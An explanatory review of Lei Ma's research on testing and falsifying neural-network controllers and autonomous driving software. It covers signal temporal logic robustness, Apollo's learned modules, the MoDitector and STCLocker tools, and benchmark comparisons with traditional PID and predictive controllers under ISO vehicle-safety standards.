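# Lei Ma's work on testing autonomous driving and AI-enabled cyber-physical systems

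## Lei Ma's research programme and the concepts behind it

Lei Ma is a software engineering researcher who works on cyber-physical systems, in which software monitors and controls a physical machine such as a car, an engine, a chemical reactor or a robot arm. Ma and his co-authors study what happens when a trained neural network takes over part of the control, and how engineers can test, analyse and repair the resulting system. Their work matters to anyone who has to certify a neural network controller, which means formally judging, on evidence, that it meets a safety standard. Engineers developed certification methods on controllers they had designed by hand, and these methods may not carry over to a controller that learned its behaviour by trial and error.

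Ma has been an associate professor at the University of Tokyo since April 2023 and holds a part-time shared post at the University of Alberta in Canada. He held both posts in March 2026, when he gave a keynote at a research seminar in Japan, according to the organisers' report, *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026). He became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a position under Canada's national AI strategy, in 2021, and is listed as one on CIFAR's profile page *Lei Ma*, which has a 2025 copyright notice. Two other connections are harder to date. The Autoware Foundation, which supports open-source driving software, presents his Tokyo group on its page *University of Tokyo*, where the newest papers are from 2023. An undated Future Energy Systems profile, *Ma, Lei*, describes him as a member of SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC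 standards committee on AI. It gives only his Alberta post, so it probably predates his move to Tokyo, and his membership in 2026 is unconfirmed.

Ma's group works from the premise, stated in Momentum Lab's *Research*, that foundational research from the AI community will not produce trustworthy systems without contributions from software engineering and control. The lab calls the combined field machine learning system engineering. Amii's *Lei Ma*, a profile from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, covers the other half of the programme, which is quality assurance for both single models ("unit level") and whole systems. A network can score well when tested alone and still contribute to a crash, or make an error that the software around it compensates for, so Ma's group has also studied a complete driving system, Baidu's Apollo. His work outside driving and control includes video-game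 testing, deepfake detection and smart contracts.

In public talks, Ma has discussed assurance in general terms. According to the abstract of his 2024 keynote, in ICEA's *Keynote Speech Information*, AI systems evolve quickly without comprehensive quality assurance, and standards for quality, reliability and safety are poorly integrated. In the March 2026 keynote, as Zheng and colleagues summarise it, he argued that the formal methods used for traditional software give binary answers (a proof or a counterexample), whereas large general-purpose AI models call for statistical and probabilistic analysis. He asked how to derive statistical bounds for these models and which of their properties can be formally verified. His interests have been moving towards such models, and in November 2025 he co-organised a meeting on them, NII Shonan Meeting's *Engineering Trustworthy Foundation Models*. Neither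 keynote summary covers vehicle certification, which another speaker, Mitra Nasri of Eindhoven University of Technology, addressed at the 2026 seminar. Evidence of Ma's views on certifying a learned controller therefore has to come from the papers he has co-written.

### The control loop

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which Ma co-wrote, sets out most of the vocabulary and introduces a benchmark of nine control systems. It divides a cyber-physical system into a plant, the physical part, and a controller, the software that acts on it. The controller reads the plant's current state and an external input from the surroundings, then computes a command. The command and the current state determine the plant's next state, which the controller reads to begin the loop again.

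In adaptive cruise control, the example used from here on, the external input is the acceleration of the car in front (the lead car), and the command is the acceleration of the car behind it (the ego car). The ego car should travel at the speed its driver has set while the gap to the lead car is greater than a safe distance. Otherwise, it should follow the lead car's speed.

Traditional controllers come in several designs. A PID controller works from the error *e*, the difference between the value wanted and the value measured, and adds up three terms:

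*u*(*t*) = *K*<sub>P</sub> *e*(*t*) + *K*<sub>I</sub> ∫ *e* d*t* + *K*<sub>D</sub> d*e*/d*t*

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated past error, and the third to how the error is changing. In a steam condenser, for instance, *e* is the deviation from the desired pressure and *u* is the flow of cooling water. An engineer tunes the three coefficients, which are the control law's only parameters.

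Model predictive control, the usual choice for cruise control in the benchmark, is more elaborate and uses a simple linear model of how both cars move. At every step, the controller takes new measurements, predicts the cars' motion over a short period ahead, calculates which acceleration gives the best result while keeping the safe distance, and applies it.

An AI controller replaces this calculation with a neural network. Song and colleagues train theirs by deep reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in simulation, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to collect more reward over time. For cruise control, the reward rises as the ego car approaches its set speed and falls when the gap drops below the safe distance. After training, the network turns each observation directly into an acceleration.

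A predictive controller handles the safe distance explicitly each time it picks an acceleration. The network was instead penalised during training for breaking the safe distance, and no individual weight corresponds to that requirement afterwards. A network can earn an excellent average reward and still break the requirement on some rare sequence of inputs. Engineers can't identify that sequence by reading the weights, which is why researchers are interested in testing.

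### From a requirement to a number

To test a controller automatically, one needs a requirement that a computer can check. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its building blocks are inequalities, joined by "not", "and" and "until". From these one can construct "always" (written □) and "eventually" (◇), each with a time interval attached. The hard safety requirement for cruise control is:

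□<sub>[0,50]</sub> (*d*<sub>rel</sub> ≥ *d*<sub>safe</sub>)

This formula means that the gap *d*<sub>rel</sub> is at least the safe distance *d*<sub>safe</sub> at every moment from 0 to 50 seconds. A car could satisfy this by never moving, so Song and colleagues add a liveness requirement, ◇<sub>[0,50]</sub> (*v*<sub>ego</sub> ≥ 1), which requires the ego car to reach a speed of at least 1 at some point in that period.

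STL also comes with a robustness value, a number that measures how far a run is from violating the requirement. For a plain inequality the value is the margin by which it holds. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the interval and "eventually" takes the largest. For the safety requirement above, that gives:

robustness = min over 0 ≤ *t* ≤ 50 of ( *d*<sub>rel</sub>(*t*) − *d*<sub>safe</sub>(*t*) )

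Suppose that in a simulated 50-second run the gap is 48 metres after 10 seconds, when the safe distance is 36; 31 metres after 23 seconds, when it is 28; and 40 metres at the end, when it is 32. (These numbers, and those in the table below, are invented for illustration.) The margins are 12, 3 and 8 metres. If the margin was never smaller than 3 metres, the robustness value of the run is 3. The smallest margin determines the value for the whole run, which is appropriate for a safety requirement.

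Falsification is a search for an input that drives this number below zero. The search program treats the system as a black box: it chooses an input signal, runs the simulation, and sees only what comes out. It begins with random inputs, then proposes new ones near those that scored lowest, and stops when it finds a negative value or exhausts its budget of simulations. For the cruise controller, the input is the lead car's behaviour, and a search might go like this:

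| Simulation | Lead car's behaviour | Robustness value (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steady speed throughout | 12.0 |
| 2 | Brakes gently at 20 s | 7.5 |
| 3 | Brakes harder at 20 s | 3.0 |
| 4 | Same braking, but at 30 s | 4.1 |
| 5 | Speeds up for 10 s, then brakes hard | 0.8 |
| 6 | Speeds up for 15 s, then brakes hard | −0.6 |

The fourth attempt made things safer, so the search dropped that change and tried another. A test that returned only pass or fail would have given five identical passes, which wouldn't have shown where to look next. The sixth run is a counterexample that anyone with the same model can replay. The two cars need not have touched. If the safe distance at the critical moment was 30 metres, they were still 29.4 metres apart. A violation is a breach of the stated requirement, and how dangerous it is depends on how sensibly the requirement was written.

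### Why a failed search proves little

A lead car can speed up and slow down in infinitely many ways over 50 seconds, and a search tries a few hundred. The search can also get stuck. If harder braking keeps lowering the score a little, it may keep refining the braking and never sample the stop-and-go traffic where the real weakness lies.

Song and colleagues ran four search algorithms against a cruise controller trained with a reinforcement learning method called TD3, giving each algorithm 30 attempts of up to 300 simulations. One algorithm found a violation in 25 attempts, another in 16, and the other two in none. An engineer who used only one of the unsuccessful algorithms would have reported no violations for a controller that another algorithm made fail in most attempts.

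Random testing usually finds fewer violations than guided search, but it supports a statistical claim. If 100 independently drawn inputs all pass, the true failure rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, because 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05. This bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way, and a car that violated its safety requirement on 3% of 50-second drives would be far too dangerous. The inputs in a guided search depend on one another by design, so a search that finds no violations does not provide an estimate of the failure rate.

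Formal verification aims to provide a guarantee that testing cannot. At the 2026 seminar, Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University described the problem for a neural network as specifying a set of permitted inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, then proving that the network maps every permitted input to an acceptable output. The proof therefore covers permitted inputs that nobody thought to test.

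Verifying a neural network takes a lot of computation. In a common type of network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so *n* units allow up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, and an exact proof may have to deal with a great many of them. Verification tools reduce this work by replacing the exact set of possible outputs with a larger, simpler set that contains it. If every output in the larger set is acceptable, the proof is complete. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the unacceptable outputs may be ones the network cannot produce. According to Zheng and colleagues, Johnson said that current methods can analyse networks with on the order of 100 million parameters, but that the field has concentrated mostly on image classification.

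Controller networks are usually far smaller than that, but they are still hard to verify because they run in a loop. At ten decisions a second, a 50-second drive contains 500 passes through the network and the plant, and the excess added to the set at one pass feeds into the next. Over a long enough run, the computed set can grow until it includes collisions that no real run could produce. If the driving system uses cameras, it is also hard to state what "every permitted input" means for images of a street. Participants at the seminar concluded that full verification of realistic machine learning pipelines is still infeasible. They also judged neural coverage metrics, which testers use to measure how thoroughly they have exercised a network, too weak to support a meaningful safety argument.

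### What the road-vehicle standards ask

Somebody certifying a learned component for a production car will work with three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

The oldest, ISO 26262, concerns functional safety. Its part on software (ISO, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions in safety-related electronic systems, and sets requirements for each stage of development, from specifying the software's safety requirements through design and unit verification to testing the embedded software. It explicitly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well the system works when nothing is broken. This is a large omission for a learned controller, because a network can run exactly as trained and still brake too late if it never learned to cope with a lead car that speeds up and then stops. That is not a malfunction in the standard's sense, unlike a programming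 error that sends the wrong acceleration to the engine.

ISO 21448 fills much of the gap. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These can lie in the specification, if nobody foresaw a situation, or in a component's performance. The standard gives guidance on design, verification, validation and activities after release, and includes misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. It applies where safety depends on the vehicle's awareness of its surroundings through complex sensors and algorithms, so it suits driver assistance and automated driving. It does not cover an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, and one of the nine systems in Song and colleagues' benchmark is a fuel controller of roughly that kind.

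The newest document, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), deals with AI directly and does include the engine. It adapts and extends the two older standards for AI elements in a vehicle. The manufacturer has to construct an assurance argument for each project, which is a structured case, backed by evidence, that the AI elements pose no unreasonable risk. There is no list of tests to pass, because ISO says the applications are too varied and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements that would reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The document covers the evidence for the argument, including data sets, testing, safety analysis and monitoring on the road, and calls for re-evaluating the argument after release. One subclause deals with deriving safety requirements for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. No clause heading mentions reinforcement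 learning, the method used for most of the controllers in Ma's studies.

All three remain in force in late 2026, and ISO has marked them for revision. On 14 October 2026 ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a draft third edition of ISO 26262's Part 8, whose topics include how much confidence to place in software tools. ISO's *New work items* (2026) lists a proposed "Part 1: Definitions and concepts" for PAS 8800, which suggests the single document will become a series.

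Falsification results could serve as test evidence in an assurance argument, but because they come from simulations, someone also has to show that the simulation resembles real driving conditions. ISO has only just begun to standardise that step for automated driving. On 5 November 2026, Highways News reported in *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* that developers, test organisations and regulators now have a common way to show that virtual test results are trustworthy enough to use.

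## Studies of driving software in code and in simulation

A cruise controller can be a single network, but software that drives a car through a city contains many networks connected by ordinary code. In *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2020), Ma and three colleagues at Concordia University in Montreal examined these connections in version 5.0 of Baidu's open-source Apollo, which had about 621,000 lines of code. Baidu has since released newer versions, so the findings describe an outdated one.

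### Learned models inside Apollo 5.0

Peng and colleagues located the models by searching for their file types, then traced each model's inputs and outputs through the code by hand. They counted 28 models, which recognize traffic lights, find lanes, detect obstacles and predict where other road users will go. Apollo offers several models for some of these tasks, and a configuration file determines which one runs, so two cars with the same version of Apollo can run different models.

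The models also depend on one another. Apollo uses the lane positions from one model to calibrate the camera, and this calibration adjusts the positions of obstacles detected by another model, so an error in a lane line can shift the computed position of a parked van. Apollo also uses the lane lines, along with a car's recent movement, to predict where the car will go, so the same error can affect that prediction.

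The traffic-light chain shows how much of the work ordinary code does:

1. Apollo looks up its position on a high-definition map. If the map shows a traffic light there, the camera images go on to the next step.
2. A detection network draws boxes around possible lights and scores each one. Code then deletes boxes with a negative area, which cannot exist, and boxes that overlap others by 60% or more.
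3. Apollo picks one of three recognition networks according to the shape of the light. The network gives a probability for red, yellow, green and black, where black means uncertain.
4. The colour with the highest probability wins. If no probability exceeds 0.5, the result is black.
5. A tracker, which is ordinary code, compares the result with the light's recent colour. If the light was steadily red a moment ago and the new result is black, the tracker restores red. It also applies rules of common sense, such as that a yellow light does not turn green next.

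Suppose that, in glare, the recognition network outputs 0.45 for red, 0.25 for yellow, 0.10 for green and 0.20 for black (invented numbers). The threshold changes the result to black, and the tracker changes it back to red. A test of steps 3 and 4 alone would record a failure that never reaches the part of Apollo that plans the route. Conversely, even accurate networks will miss a new traffic light if it is not on the map. Peng and colleagues warn that an outdated map may be a single point of failure.

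Similar code surrounds the other models. Apollo tracks obstacles over time and merges detections from the cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). It discards weak detections using thresholds, which default to 0.95 for one lane network and 0.1 for clusters of LiDAR points. Users can change most of these thresholds in a configuration file, which alters how the car behaves without retraining. Test results for a network therefore apply only to the thresholds used in the test.

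Peng and colleagues also ran Apollo on 9.98 seconds of data recorded on a real drive. Of the 1,994 methods (individual routines) in the perception and prediction components, 709 ran at least once, with an average of 1,965 executions per method. In the rest of Apollo, only 3.5% of methods ran. Because the data were recorded, Apollo's decisions couldn't affect later sensor readings, so the replay shows which code runs often but not whether the car would have driven safely.

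Baidu's automated tests, which run on every new build, exercised 13.3% of Apollo's branches, 21.5% of its lines and 33.9% of its functions. A branch is one possible outcome of a decision in the code, such as whether a probability exceeds 0.5. The branch figure is the most worrying because the filters and corrections in the traffic-light chain are mostly such decisions. The tests covered perception better than the other components, and Apollo's developers confirmed that they put extra effort into it. These percentages exclude Baidu's road trials and its tests of the models.

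Apollo had reached version 7.0.0 by December 2021, according to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which Ma co-wrote. *Moving Forward* (Wang, Maleki and colleagues, 2024), a review of hardware and software, still describes Apollo as a platform made of separate modules, so the basic design has lasted. But the count of 28 models and the coverage figures are for version 5.0 and may no longer be accurate.

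### Finding the module behind a collision

If later code can compensate for a model's errors, a tester needs to know which errors it doesn't compensate for. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which Ma co-authored, measured this on Pylot, an academic driving system, in the open-source simulator CARLA. Pylot has four modules. Perception detects objects, prediction forecasts their paths, planning chooses the car's path, and control steers, accelerates and brakes.

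The researchers added random noise to the output of one module at a time in 100 simulated drives that had gone normally. They resized or shifted the perception module's bounding boxes around objects, and moved the points of predicted and planned paths. The table gives the share of drives that then ended in a system failure, averaged over three runs.

| Module disturbed | Small noise | Medium noise | Large noise |
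|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 3% (boxes changed by up to 10%) | 4% (20%) | 19% (50%) |
| Prediction | 1% (points moved by up to 0.1 m) | 17% (0.5 m) | 45% (1 m) |
| Planning | 3% (0.1 m) | 15% (0.2 m) | 31% (0.5 m) |

(Wang and colleagues print 6% for medium noise in perception, but their three runs of 3%, 1% and 9% average about 4%.)

Most small errors were harmless, and even large ones did no harm in more than half of the drives. This may be because trackers and filters, like those Peng and colleagues described in Apollo's code, can smooth out a brief mistake. But Peng and colleagues did not inject errors into Apollo, so they did not measure how much error its filters can absorb. Wang and colleagues did not trace which parts of Pylot absorbed the errors they injected.

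Random noise is also a mild test, because successive errors may partly cancel out. A network that mislocates a car in the same direction frame after frame is more dangerous. In a collision that Wang and colleagues later found, Pylot was turning left and detected the other cars too far to the left. It treated the gap as safe, kept accelerating and hit one of them.

To find such cases, the researchers built MoDitector, a tool that searches for collisions in which one chosen module made an error and the other three did not. This requires a separate error check for each module:

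- For perception, MoDitector compares the detected boxes with the true ones from the simulator and gives nearby objects more weight.
- For prediction, it compares the forecast path with the path the object really took. It first shifts the true path by perception's position error, so that this error does not count twice.
- For planning, it counts the points at which the planned path runs into the predicted position of an object.
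- For control, it compares the position and speed that the car reached with those in the plan.

Errors count only if they occur in the last half-second before the collision and exceed a set tolerance. As defined, the perception check averages over detected objects, so a car that Pylot misses completely adds nothing to the error.

The search then needs feedback on drives that did not end in a collision. MoDitector gives each of them a score:

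score = Σ (error of the target module − average error of the other modules) − smallest distance to any object

The sum covers the last half-second of the drive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in one drive the target module's errors add up to 3.0, the other modules' errors average 2.5, and the car comes within 1 metre of another. The score is 3.0 − 2.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. In a second drive, the corresponding figures are 2.0, 0.4 and 1.2 metres, so the score is 2.0 − 0.4 − 1.2 = 0.4. The search ranks the second drive higher, although the first came closer to a crash, because the second drive's errors were concentrated in the target module. A search guided by distance alone would have ranked the first drive higher and gradually concentrated on whichever module was weakest.

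MoDitector keeps a pool of promising scenarios, called seeds, and picks those with higher scores more often. It usually makes small random changes to the weather and to other vehicles' speeds in a high-scoring seed, since that seed may be close to a failure. A low-scoring seed is more likely to get new routes, speeds and weather. If the new scenario scores higher than the seed it came from, it joins the pool.

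Wang and colleagues ran three-hour searches in each of four situations, which were joining a highway, leaving one, and turning left and right at junctions without signals. MoDitector found 216.7 module-specific failures in total, averaged over three repeats, compared with 79.0 for the best competing method. Of these, 75.3 came from prediction, 71.7 from planning, 55.3 from perception and 14.3 from control. Pylot's control module is a PID controller, and the researchers note that traffic scenarios cannot produce the sudden load changes engineers normally use to test one. The low control figure may partly reflect the choice of test.

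To check whether MoDitector had identified the right module, the researchers also reran each collision with the target module's output corrected from its first error in the final half-second. This prevented about 89% of the perception and prediction collisions and all of the planning and control collisions. The planning and control result is weaker evidence because the "correct" output was to brake at once, which can prevent a collision whatever caused it.

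Other researchers wrote the two search tools in the comparison. AVFuzzer comes from a separate group, and BehAVExplor from three of Ma's MoDitector co-authors. Their developers first evaluated both tools on Apollo with the LGSVL simulator. Support for LGSVL ended in 2022, so Wang and colleagues had to adapt the tools to Pylot and CARLA, and none of their tests ran on Apollo.

### Damaged and misaligned sensor data

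Real sensor faults are less random than injected noise. In *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested seven published perception systems that combine a camera with LiDAR, none of them from Apollo. Three detect cars, two track objects over time, and two estimate the distance to every point in an image. The researchers altered data from KITTI, a public collection of recordings from real drives, to imitate rain, fog, poor light, blur and electronic noise. They tested each system on 11 kinds of damage at three strengths, for a total of 231 combinations. A system's robustness score is its performance on the damaged data divided by its performance on the clean data, so 1 means no loss.

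Fog was the worst, with an average score of 0.29, compared with 0.72 for rain and 0.96 for extra brightness. To check that the artificial weather was realistic, Gao and colleagues trained classifiers on real rain and fog, and the classifiers recognised the simulated versions about 98% of the time. This is good evidence that the simulated weather resembles real weather, though a classifier may rely on features that matter little to a system that detects cars.

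Small alignment errors did even more damage. When the researchers rotated the LiDAR by 2° around one axis, six of the seven systems scored zero and the seventh scored 0.06. (Six is the count in the paper's table; its text gives five.) The same rotation around either of the other axes left scores between 0.44 and 0.80. A LiDAR delay of 0.3 seconds cut the two tracking systems' scores from 1.0 to about 0.4, while an equal camera delay lowered them by only 10–20%.

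Engineers combine sensors partly so that a system can keep working if one fails. Yet all seven systems scored zero without LiDAR data, and three scored zero without camera images. Gao and colleagues modified two of those three by adding a path that let LiDAR information bypass the failed camera. This raised the two systems' scores without camera images by 0.94 and 0.99, but it didn't help when LiDAR data was missing.

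No car drove in this benchmark, so it cannot show which of these losses would cause a collision. MoDitector's noise experiment suggests that some might not. But a sensor that has shifted on its mount produces the same error in every frame, so a tracker that compares each frame with the last has no correct frame to rely on.

### Deadlocks between driverless cars

A driving system can also fail without hitting anything, as in a deadlock, where several driverless cars each wait for another to move. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, including Ma, 2025) looks for these deadlocks. It counts a car as waiting for another if it has stood still for five seconds and the other's predicted path crosses its own. It reports a deadlock if these relations form a circle, such as A waiting for B and B for A. To provoke a deadlock, it chooses routes that cross and adjusts departure times so that the cars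 reach the crossing point together.

The experiments ran in CARLA on two systems. Roach makes its driving decisions with a network trained by reinforcement learning, while OpenCDA is modular and lets cars communicate and cooperate. STCLocker reported 188.2 deadlocks on average, against 58.8 for the best alternative, DoppelTest, which other researchers wrote for Apollo. People who watched the recordings confirmed only about half of STCLocker's reports, or 94.6, and 34.2 of DoppelTest's. STCLocker therefore found about 2.8 times as many confirmed deadlocks, compared with 3.2 times as many reported ones.

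Human checking has a larger effect on the comparison between the two driving systems. Cheng and colleagues conclude that Roach cooperates better, because the tool reported 65.4 deadlocks for Roach and 122.8 for OpenCDA. The confirmed figures are nearly equal, at 46.4 and 48.2. The simulator also gave the cars in both systems perfect information about their surroundings, so the results cover only decisions, not errors in perception.

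Ma's work on driving has since extended to large general-purpose models. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with ten co-authors, sets out an initial roadmap for their use.

### Failures outside the critical cases

MoDitector and STCLocker focus their searches on difficult situations. This saves time, and many researchers assume that a car that handles the hard cases will also handle the easy ones. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Li, Sifakis and colleagues, who work independently of Ma, tested that assumption on eight autopilots. Four were modular (Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots of the CARLA and LGSVL simulators). The other four (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive) were end-to-end systems, in which learned networks largely replace the separate modules.

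In a typical test, the car has to join a main road. Another vehicle approaches on that road at the speed limit, and a third stands still beyond the junction. The test is easier when the approaching vehicle starts further away and when there is more room before the stationary one. From the car's acceleration and braking, Li and colleagues calculated the tightest case in which it could still merge safely. They then tested cases around that limit and easier ones.

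Five of the eight autopilots passed a harder case but failed an easier one. Apollo did so in 3.9% of lane-change tests. All four end-to-end systems did so in at least one type of scenario, at rates between 1.7% and 7.3%. A tester who ran only the hardest case and saw a pass would have missed these failures.

Searching for critical cases is still worthwhile, because failures near the limit, where a car has to choose between waiting and going, were much more common and affected all eight systems. At junctions with yield signs, Transfuser failed in this way in 71.5% of tests. But a certifier can't infer from a pass in a hard case that the autopilot will pass easier ones, unless someone has shown that it behaves consistently.

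Braking was inconsistent too. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when it began braking at that speed than when it had already slowed to it from 30. Seven of the eight autopilots had a problem of this kind, so a successful emergency stop is little evidence that the autopilot could also stop safely if it began braking partway through, at the speed it had reached by then.

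Li and colleagues also criticize how researchers count failures, for two reasons. First, some searches produce crashes that no driver could have avoided. In one analysis they cite, other vehicles were responsible for 151 of 192 accidents found by AVFuzzer. MoDitector also counts crashes as failures whether or not they were avoidable, but the reruns with corrected output suggest that most were avoidable. Second, the counts can include duplicates. DoppelTest once generated 52 accidents that represented only four distinct cases. MoDitector derives new scenarios from old ones, so its 216.7 failures probably include many variations on the same few weaknesses.

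### From simulation to the road

In the survey Ma co-wrote, Tang and colleagues describe the gap between simulated and real-world testing as a very important topic. The gap takes several forms in Ma's own studies. STCLocker skips perception. Wang and colleagues ran CARLA in a mode that keeps the simulator and the driving software in step, which makes results easier to repeat, but real traffic keeps moving while the software computes. MoDitector found 55 perception failures, but a guided search cannot show how often such failures would occur on real roads.

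The simulated car can also be wrong. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) found unrealistic assumptions about acceleration and braking in tests of Apollo, Autoware and the two simulator autopilots. A gap that is safe for a car with unrealistically strong brakes may be fatal for a real one. Road layouts are also limited, with only two roundabouts in total across CARLA's ten built-in maps.

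Driving on real roads avoids these problems but takes far too long to be the main evidence. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take more than 11 billion miles to demonstrate a vehicle's safety with reasonable statistical confidence. Many of those miles would also be uninformative, because both careful and reckless software could get a car through a green light on an empty road.

As a compromise, engineers can recreate a simulated collision on a closed test course, using a real car and obstacles they control. If the real car also fails, the simulation was accurate for that case. None of Ma's driving experiments described above included this step.

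## Experiments comparing AI controllers with traditional ones

Song and colleagues built their benchmark, the source of the cruise-control example, to compare neural-network controllers with traditional ones. A certifier who learns that a neural network failed some tests also needs to know whether a traditional controller would have passed them. They took nine published control systems, each with its own traditional controller, and trained neural networks to do the same job. They kept the machine and the requirements the same, so the controller should account for any difference in the results.

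| System | Task | Traditional controller |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance from the lead car | Model predictive control |
| Lane keeping | Stay in the centre of the lane | Model predictive control |
| Parking | Park on a target spot | Model predictive control |
| Chemical reactor | Move the reaction to a new conversion rate | Model predictive control |
| Rocket | Land on a target position | Model predictive control |
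| Fuel control | Hold the ratio of air to fuel in an engine | PI (PID without the third term) plus feedforward |
| Wind turbine | Hold key components at the values demanded | PID plus a lookup table |
| Steam condenser | Hold the pressure | PID |
| Water tank | Hold the water level | PID |

Companies usually keep such models secret, so the researchers took theirs from MATLAB toolboxes and research papers. They call the systems industry-level, but these are published examples rather than software from commercial products. All nine run in Simulink, a program in which engineers build systems from connected blocks.

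For each system, the researchers tried several learning algorithms, network settings and reward functions, and kept what worked best. Their results cover 23 networks, with one to four per system. In the results, DDPG, TD3, PPO, A2C and SAC are the reinforcement learning algorithms.

The requirements fall into five classes. For cruise control they are:

- **Hard safety:** the gap never falls below the safe distance.
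- **Soft safety:** the car should not exceed its set speed. The researchers measure the average and largest excess instead of counting passes and failures.
- **Steady state:** at some point the gap stays at least 0.2 above the safe distance for 40 seconds.
- **Resilience:** whenever the gap drops below that level, it recovers within one second.
- **Liveness:** the car does eventually move.

Some classes don't apply everywhere. Only five of the systems have a resilience requirement, for instance.

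### Results on random inputs

Song and colleagues first ran the controllers on 100 random inputs per system. The traditional controllers matched or beat the networks on hard safety in seven of the nine systems. The difference was small in four of those seven (cruise control, lane keeping, the reactor and fuel control). The networks did worse at parking and on the wind turbine. They probably also did worse on the rocket, since it is missing from the researchers' list of six systems on which the networks did well.

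The networks did better than the PID controllers on the steam condenser and the water tank. The PID controllers produced oscillating signals that briefly overshot the error limit, while the networks gave steadier commands. The researchers used the traditional controller that came with each system, so better tuning might have removed some of the overshoot.

The networks did better on the other requirements. They achieved a good average error in seven systems, compared with five for the traditional controllers, and held a steady state wherever that requirement applied. But a network could do well on one requirement and fail another. The DDPG parking network recovered well from disturbances but violated the hard safety requirement, so the researchers did not consider it reliable.

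They attribute the parking and turbine results to the need for one reward to balance several requirements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one way of driving earns 95 points for speed but breaks the safe distance once in every 100 drives, with a penalty of 50 points each time, so it averages 94.5 points. A more careful way earns 93 points and never breaks the safe distance. Training favours the first, although only the second meets the hard safety requirement. A penalty of 500 points would make training favour the second, but too large a penalty may teach the car to stay too far back and miss its set speed.

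This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, for example by adding requirements one at a time. Lane keeping has the same five classes of requirement as parking, and the networks did well on it in the random runs, so the number of requirements can't be the whole cause. The researchers also suggest that a single network may struggle to produce several control outputs at once.

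In every system, at least one controller completed the random runs without violating the hard safety requirements. Passing a hundred runs can't rule out rare failures, so the researchers used falsification.

### Results of the guided search

They used four search algorithms: Global Nelder-Mead, CMA-ES, simulated annealing and SOAR. Each ran for 30 trials per controller, with up to 300 simulations per trial. The table lists the algorithms in that order and shows how many of the 30 trials found a hard-safety violation.

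| System | Traditional controller | AI controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3, 16, 2, 0 | DDPG 1, 0, 1, 0; TD3 25, 16, 0, 0; SAC 1, 9, 1, 0 |
| Lane keeping | 30, 27, 24, 30 | DDPG 0, 0, 0, 0; PPO 30, 28, 29, 30; A2C 30, 30, 29, 30; SAC 30, 28, 30, 30 |
| Parking | 0, 0, 0, 0 | DDPG and TD3 both 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| Chemical reactor | 28, 30, 30, 30 | DDPG, PPO and TD3 all 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Rocket | 20, 16, 13, 9 | DDPG 30, 30, 30, 30 |
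| Fuel control | 0, 0, 9, 11 | DDPG 0, 0, 0, 0; PPO 30, 10, 0, 0; A2C 30, 4, 0, 0 |
| Wind turbine | 30, 0, 20, 30 | DDPG and PPO both 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Steam condenser | 30, 30, 30, 30 | DDPG, PPO and A2C all 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Water tank | 30, 30, 30, 30 | DDPG and TD3 both 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The traditional controllers look much worse in these searches than they did on random inputs. The searches made eight of the nine fail, compared with 11 of the 23 networks. In six systems, at least one network passed all 120 trials. The traditional controller was clearly better only in parking, where no search algorithm made it fail, while both networks failed in the first simulation of every trial.

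In the lane-keeping task, none of the four algorithms made the DDPG network violate its requirement, but each made the PPO network do so in at least 28 trials. Test results for one trained network are therefore poor evidence about another, even if both have the same task and requirement.

The wind turbine results are hard to reconcile. On random inputs, the networks did worse than the traditional controller on hard safety, yet 240 guided trials found no violation in either network. The guided trials begin with random inputs, so they should have quickly found a violation that random inputs had already produced. Song and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, and neither ranking for the turbine is safe to rely on.

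### Does falsification fall short on AI controllers?

Song and colleagues conclude that it does, because the algorithms failed to find violations in several networks. But finding no violations could mean either that the search failed or that the controller is safe. In *RQ2*, an online supplement to the paper, the researchers accept both explanations. They take the lack of violations for the reactor as a sign of good controllers "to a certain extent". They partly attribute failed searches in general to the choice of algorithm. They also suggest that networks create more local minima, which are dips in the robustness value where a search can get stuck, but they don't report measuring how many there are.

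Their table does allow a fairer comparison. If one algorithm finds a violation in a controller, any other algorithm that scores zero on that controller has missed a violation. Eleven networks had a known violation, which makes 44 pairings of a network with an algorithm, and nine of these (20%) scored zero. Eight traditional controllers had a known violation, and four of their 32 pairings (13%) scored zero. The difference is small for so few controllers.

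All nine misses on networks came from cruise control and fuel control, as did three of the four misses on traditional controllers, so the system being searched may matter more than the type of controller. In fuel control, simulated annealing broke the traditional controller in 9 trials and SOAR in 11, but neither ever broke the PPO network. Global Nelder-Mead broke the network in 30 trials and CMA-ES in 10, but neither ever broke the traditional controller.

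Failures were also sometimes easier to find in the networks. In successful trials on lane keeping, the algorithms needed averages of 7 to 33 simulations to find one in the PPO network and 31 to 115 to find one in the traditional controller.

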